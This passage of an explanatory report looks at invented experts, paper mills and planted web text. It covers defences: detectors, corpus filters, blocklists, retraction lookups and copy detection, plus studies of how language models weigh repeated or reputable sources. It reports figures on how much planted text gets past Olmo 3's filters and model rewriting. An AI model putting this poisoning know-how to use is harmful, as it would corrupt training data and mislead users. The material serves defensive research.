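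Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of an error. If an author writes an abstract and a chatbot edits it lightly, flagging it could count as correctly detecting AI text or as falsely accusing a human writer. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) treats these as separate interpretations whose error rates can't be compared directly.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not establish whether a paper is fraudulent or an expert is genuine. Topaz and colleagues cite an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs of AI-assisted writing. If every paper-mill paper showed the same signs, finding them in a paper would raise the probability of fraud from 2% to only about 2.2%. Some reporters also told Qwoted's chief executive that they didn't mind if genuine experts used a chatbot.

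Forgers can adapt to a detector within minutes if they can use it themselves. Qwoted gave journalists and PR people access to a detection tool, then restricted it for those sending pitches. Its chief executive said that dishonest senders had used the tool to adjust their text until it scored as fully human. Press Gazette's own checking tool, Made by Humans, is for publishers (Ponsford, 2026, *Press Gazette launches newsroom tool to stop AI fakes before publication*). Limiting access should make it harder for senders to test their text in advance, though they can still buy other detectors.

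### Who pays for the checks

In the 2% example, the screen flags 4,900 genuine papers and 1,800 fake ones, so most authors who face questions and delays have done nothing wrong. If each genuine paper had an independent 5% risk of being flagged, an honest researcher who submitted ten papers would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

In practice the risks probably aren't independent, because a screen that treats a free email address or a sudden increase in output as suspicious may flag the same person every time. A doctor at a small hospital without its own email system could have trouble at one journal after another, while a professor at a well-known university never does. Publishers could reduce the harm by treating a flag as a reason to ask the author privately, and by accepting other evidence, such as original data or confirmation from a colleague.

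Newspapers place a similar burden on real experts with little online presence. Checks that rely on visibility may exclude some of these experts and admit well-prepared fakes. Press Gazette reports that some PR professionals also worry that invented experts are drowning out real ones, so doing nothing can hurt the same experts.

New writers have no established contacts to vouch for them. Brendan Maher, the features editor at Nature, told Columbia Journalism Review that he now has to mistrust anyone new who approaches him. Impersonation can also hurt established journalists. The real Caroline Williams doesn't know how many editors now avoid her name because of the impostor.

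Another approach is to make submitters do more of the work. For its 2027 edition, the theoretical computer science conference STOC requires a video of an author explaining each paper. Its program committee writes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may submit at most five papers, and their names and submissions are public.

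Preparing a video for each paper takes honest authors some time, but reviewers can watch only the ones they need. The requirement would be a bigger obstacle for a paper mill, whose customers may never have read the papers they bought. A customer could still read out a script written by a chatbot, and a video generator could replace the customer. The requirement may be hardest on honest authors who are uncomfortable speaking English on camera.

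The conference's public list showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The total rose despite the videos, but nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them.

Live questions would be harder to rehearse. A ten-minute interview for each STOC submission would take about 280 hours in total, or seven hours for each member of a committee of 40. For the 200,000 papers that pass through the Integrity Hub every month, the same interviews would occupy more than 200 people full-time. Publishers could interview only authors whose papers a screen had flagged, but in the 2% example nearly three quarters of those authors would be honest.

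## Checking sources when a training corpus is built or a question is answered

When an editor misses an invented expert, an AI developer has two more chances to stop the material. The developer can leave the page out of a training corpus, or have its chatbot check the page before using it in an answer. Nobody can contact the employer of every expert quoted in billions of documents, so checks on a corpus have to be automatic. A chatbot reads only a few pages for each question, so it can check each one more thoroughly.

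### Why quality filters pass fluent text

To count as English in Olmo 3's corpus, a page must have more than a 65% chance of being English, according to language software, and contain at least two very common words, such as "the". Its quality score must also pass a threshold that depends on the topic. Graf and colleagues put pages with planted comments through the filters. Of these pages, 28.8% passed the rules on length, repetition and similar features. The language filter then passed 40.4% of those, and the quality filter passed 47.1% of the pages still left.

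The filters remove a great deal of text, but they can't distinguish an invented therapist's advice about morning sunlight from a real therapist's, because both are ordinary English. *Attacks by Content* (2025) notes similar experience in automated fact-checking, where a claim's wording isn't enough to show whether it is true, especially when a language model has imitated the style of true claims.

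Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tried this, the rewriting removed planted text meant to produce gibberish but kept about two thirds of the planted claims meant to change beliefs. Rewriting is meant to preserve a page's meaning, which includes any claims planted in it.

### Blocking and down-weighting websites

A list of bad websites is very easy to apply. Olmo 3's filters include one, and the developers of TildeOpen excluded sites under EU sanctions. A search tool can also block a site when it answers a question, though this doesn't affect what the model learned in training.

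The main weakness of a list is that it covers only the sites somebody has put on it, and it missed most of the pro-Russian search results that Tonneau and colleagues examined. An operator can also register a new address in minutes.

Developers can instead down-weight a doubtful site by training on fewer of its pages. This harms honest sites less but works poorly against a network that publishes in bulk. At a tenth of the normal weight, the 40,000 English Pravda pages in Common Crawl would still count as 4,000, and they might be most of the text on a subject that nobody else covers.

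If a site isn't on any list, a chatbot can search for existing fact-checks of its claims. According to *Attacks by Content*, this works well because misleading claims are often repeated. The same paper describes a technique that stops planted passages from obscuring the information in genuine ones, but the search must have found at least one genuine passage, and in a data void it may not.

### Comments, press releases and earlier versions

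Graf and colleagues suggest three changes to how developers process web pages, though they tested none of them. Developers could remove readers' comments or filter them separately, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare copies of a page from different crawls.

The first two are kinds of *provenance-aware filtering*, which treats text differently depending on who put it on the page. Comments may be easier to separate than it sounds, because 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues found used the same software, WordPress. But some sites, such as forums, consist mostly of users' posts, and removing those would discard useful answers along with the planted ones.

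Paid press releases need similar treatment. When DFRLab gave Llama a company's name, the model reliably produced the phone number and web address from that company's paid announcement. It also completed the Chinese state broadcaster's press release. A developer could label such text as advertising when it appears on a press release site. But the label is easily lost, because a newspaper may cut the credit line or quote the release's invented expert in its own article, and the quotation then counts as the page's own text.

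Comparing copies of a page over time could catch some covert edits. On Wikipedia, 4hgoat's changes to Amish Shah's article lasted from 21 September to 8 October 2026. A developer with copies from 1 September, 1 October and 1 November would find the added text only in the October copy. The developer could leave new text out of the corpus until a later crawl shows whether the site's editors have kept it.

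This method fails when the fabrication was there from the start, because no clean version exists to compare it with. Legitimate pages also change constantly, so most warnings would be false. Later copies could still help with newspapers. If a developer noticed that several outlets had deleted their articles about Barbara Santini, it could remove its own older copies. One missing page is weak evidence, since pages also disappear by accident.

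### Matching papers against retraction records

Crossref, an organisation that registers DOIs for scholarly publishers, acquired the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and made it free to download. A developer can look up the DOI of each paper in its corpus in the database, then remove any retracted papers or attach their retraction notices. A chatbot can run the same check on a paper before citing it.

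A lookup should be far more reliable than relying on the model's memory, which usually failed in Thelwall's test.

Checking a training corpus against the database won't catch papers that journals haven't retracted, which include most suspected paper-mill articles, or papers retracted after training. Matching DOIs also misses news stories and clinical guidelines that repeat a retracted paper's findings.

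### What shared errors reveal

A developer can also check whether several sources are independent or copied from one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how to detect copying from the sources' answers alone. If two students both write that Toulouse is the capital of France, one has probably copied from the other, whereas both writing Paris would be little evidence of copying.

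Suppose each website gets an item wrong with probability ε = 0.1, and there are n = 20 equally likely wrong answers. A copier takes each item from the other site with probability c = 0.8 and otherwise answers independently. For one item, the probabilities are:

| What the two sites do | If independent | If one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the same wrong answer | ε²/n = 0.0005 | cε + (1 − c)ε²/n = 0.0801 | 160 |
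| Give the same right answer | (1 − ε)² = 0.81 | c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)² = 0.882 | 1.09 |
| Give different answers | 0.1895 | 0.0379 | 0.2 |

The last column shows the factor by which each observation multiplies the odds of copying. A shared error multiplies them by 160, and a shared truth by only 1.09, so it takes about 60 shared truths to raise the odds as much as one shared error. Each disagreement divides the odds by five.

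If there was a 20% chance of copying to begin with, a comparison of 20 items could come out like this:

| Same right answer | Same wrong answer | Different answers | Probability of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 58% |
| 18 | 0 | 2 | 4% |
| 18 | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| 18 | 2 | 0 | over 99.99% |

The method then reduces the copier's vote. A site that copies 80% of its items from one other site counts as 0.2 of a vote, so one original and four such copiers have 1.8 votes in total instead of five. This applies the earlier calculation about five accounts run by one person.

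Finding which sources copied and finding which answers are wrong each depend on the other. Dong and colleagues start with a guess and recalculate both in turn until the results settle. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, warn that a heavily copied source can win the first vote if the calculation ignores copying at that stage. Its errors are then treated as true, and sharing true answers is poor evidence of copying.

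A test of the method used data from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. The results were checked against the covers of 100 books. Choosing the most common answer gave the right authors 71% of the time. Accounting for copying between shops raised this to 83%, and adding each shop's accuracy and similar spellings raised it to 89%.

The method is much easier to defeat when the false claim is isolated. In a simulation with 25 other sources, 1,000 sources that copied everything from one another couldn't get the method to accept even one false answer. Four sources could get one accepted if they were accurate about everything else and copied only 80% of their items. Getting five false answers accepted took more than 700 such sources. A think tank that republishes sound scholarship and adds one misleading index resembles the group of four.

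Bookshop listings also suit the method unusually well, because every shop gives the same kind of information in the same form. To apply it to news articles, software would first have to turn them into comparable claims. People can make the same mistake independently, for instance by relying on out-of-date information, so a common mistake is weaker evidence of copying than an unusual one.

### Copies and rewrites in the news

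Comparing the wording of articles is simpler. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most were legitimate, such as agency reports and stories shared by newspapers with the same owner.

They then tested whether language models treat copies as confirmation. Each model read reports of a false claim about an invented person and judged whether the claim was true. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after reading one report and 90% after reading three identical reports from different outlets. The small Llama 3.2's acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71%.

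Their remedy is to group the copies and show the model one report from each group. They tried it on 15,084 real articles with false claims inserted:

| What the model saw | False claims phi4 accepted | False claims Llama 3.2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| All reports | 57–67% | 56–62% |
| One per group, when the attacker copied | 9% | 7% |
| One per group, when the attacker had a chatbot reword each copy | 14% | 9% |
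| One per group, when the chatbot also invented details | 34% | 25% |

The cost was that phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims and Llama 10 points fewer.

Comparing wording alone caught 92% of lightly edited copies but none of the 200 articles that a chatbot had reworded. Metales and colleagues added a test of whether the later article contains new names, dates or figures. That test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. It caught only 17% of articles in which journalists had drawn on the same source, because journalists usually add new details. If five journalists each wrote a fresh article around one press release, their articles would probably still look like five independent sources.

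Simply counting groups is risky because one missed copy looks like a second source. If the software catches 92% of copies, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%. With 30 copies, the chance rises to 92%. The method also doesn't guard against outlets that agree to tell the same lie without copying one another.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, examined 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed the service's own check for correctness. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that all traced back to the same source.

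### Teaching models to weigh sources

Even if a model receives only independent sources, it still has to weigh each one by its reliability. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested this with Learn2Discern, presented in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news outlet had given a different figure, and recorded how much the model's answer changed. The test used 132 real outlets with expert reliability scores and covered 13 models in nearly 670,000 trials.

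A model that weighed sources well would shift its answers further in response to claims from reliable outlets. For every model tested, the correlation between the size of the shift and the outlet's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models were better at recognising claims that would bring them closer to the truth, but no better at preferring reliable outlets. The newest model tested was GPT-5, and developers have since released more capable ones.

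Ashkinaze and colleagues then separated two possible causes. A model might misjudge a source, for example by rating a fringe website highly, or it might rate the website poorly and adopt its figure anyway. When they asked models to rate each outlet first, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.41 with the experts' scores, so misjudgement was common. How far the models moved their answers had a correlation of only 0.46 with their own ratings, so their answers often didn't reflect those ratings either. Giving a model better information about outlets would improve its ratings but wouldn't make it use them.

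Other experiments isolate the second fault by telling the model how reliable the source is. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), a Gemma and a Qwen model shifted towards a predictor's answer even when the prompt described the predictor as right 25% of the time, which is chance level with four options, or as never right. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) found large differences between models. Gemma followed a wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable, whereas Qwen3-32B did so at similar rates in both cases.

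Models can use a track record when they are given one. In Guan's *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026), six models read 20 weeks of river forecasts by two villagers, one of whom was right 18 times and the other 10. All six gave more credence to the better forecaster's new river predictions. Goldman thought track records might be a layperson's best evidence, but a chatbot rarely finds such a clear one on the web.

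Training can improve how models use sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that 13 models generally preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users, but that repeating a claim from a less preferred source could reverse the preference. Further training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. This made the models more consistent, which helps only if their original preferences were sound.

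Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to grade how well an answer uses its sources, including whether the sources are independent, and then used the grades to train a search assistant. A separate model graded the assistant's answers, and the average grade rose from 2.83 to 4.19 out of 7. The grades measure the use of evidence, so an answer could score well and still be false if all its sources were wrong.

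A more basic change would be to label each pretraining document with its source. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that models usually train on documents without such labels and have to distinguish sources mainly by style. Researchers have trained models on documents with their web addresses attached, but so far only small models without modern post-training.

### When a good newspaper quotes an invented expert

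Most of these methods give each outlet a single score. If a newspaper quotes an invented expert in one article out of 100, a score of 99% may describe the newspaper fairly, but that article gets the same score as the other 99. A developer that filters by outlet must either keep the article with the invented expert or throw out the other 99 with it.

A newspaper's name can also outweigh an article's content. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) showed models screenshots of news articles and changed only the newspaper's name at the top. When they asked one model whether the source was credible, the probability of "yes" over "no" fell from about 99.8% for The New York Times to 1% for the National Enquirer. The outlet's name had about 1.8 times as much influence as whether the article was well sourced. A named author had no such effect. However, *Authority Bias in Language Models* found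 that in text-only tests, the label "verified source" was enough to change many correct answers.

The comparison covered eight outlets, and the ranking mostly agreed with professional ratings, so a model that treats famous newspapers as credible will often be right. But when a newspaper quotes a therapist invented by a shop, the shop gains that credibility.

A better check would score both the claim and the person making it. A chatbot could treat "Forbes reports that Dr Nicolaou recommends morning sunlight" as evidence that Forbes published the advice, then look for evidence about Dr Nicolaou that doesn't come from her employer. It would also have to consider whether the advice falls within her field, since a real art therapist has no special knowledge of home wiring. Ashkinaze and colleagues similarly point out that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, but they say nobody has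 ratings of this kind on a large scale.

### New and minority outlets

Source ratings favour outlets that raters already know. A new investigative site or a newspaper in a minority language may have no rating, and a developer that treats "unrated" as "unreliable" will exclude it. Its readers would then get answers about their own community based mainly on outsiders' accounts. Excluding it could also create data voids for propaganda to fill. Graf and colleagues warn that planted text can more easily make up a large share of online text in languages with few web pages.

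Ashkinaze and colleagues note that different rating systems broadly agree, which supporters of ratings can cite in their defense. This agreement is reassuring only if the raters reached their views independently. If they share assumptions about what a respectable newspaper looks like, they could all undervalue the same outlets.

Doing without ratings also favours established outlets, because models already respond more to popular sources. Developers could treat an unrated outlet as unknown and judge it by its record and by whether it gathers its own information. Copy detection helps because it ignores reputation. When Dong and colleagues counted only the votes of the ten most-copied bookshops, which were mostly large, they got the right authors for 58% of books, compared with 71% when they counted every shop's.

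This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a new outlet has no track record and a genuine scoop has no second source. Metales and colleagues simulated a rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently independent reports, and it rejected half the true claims. A rule like this would have rejected Press Gazette's exposure of Dr Nicolaou on the day it appeared. A chatbot can handle such a claim better than a filter can, by giving the claim and saying that only one outlet has reported it.

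### What AI developers disclose

The Allen Institute for AI publishes Olmo 3's filters, so anyone can test them, as Graf and colleagues did. An attacker can also run planted text through them in advance.

Meta says it filters out known influence operations, but outsiders would need its list of excluded sites or the corpus itself to find out how well this works.

Graf and colleagues caution that the crawlers of major AI companies may differ from Common Crawl's in what they visit, how often they return and what they discard. When a company keeps its corpus private, outsiders can't verify whether it matches papers against retraction records, compares copies of a page or labels press releases. They also can't measure how many fabricated pages such checks miss or how many genuine ones they remove.

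Search tools are easier to examine because their answers usually include links. But an ordinary user sees only the pages cited, whereas Zhao and colleagues had logs of everything Tencent's assistant retrieved.
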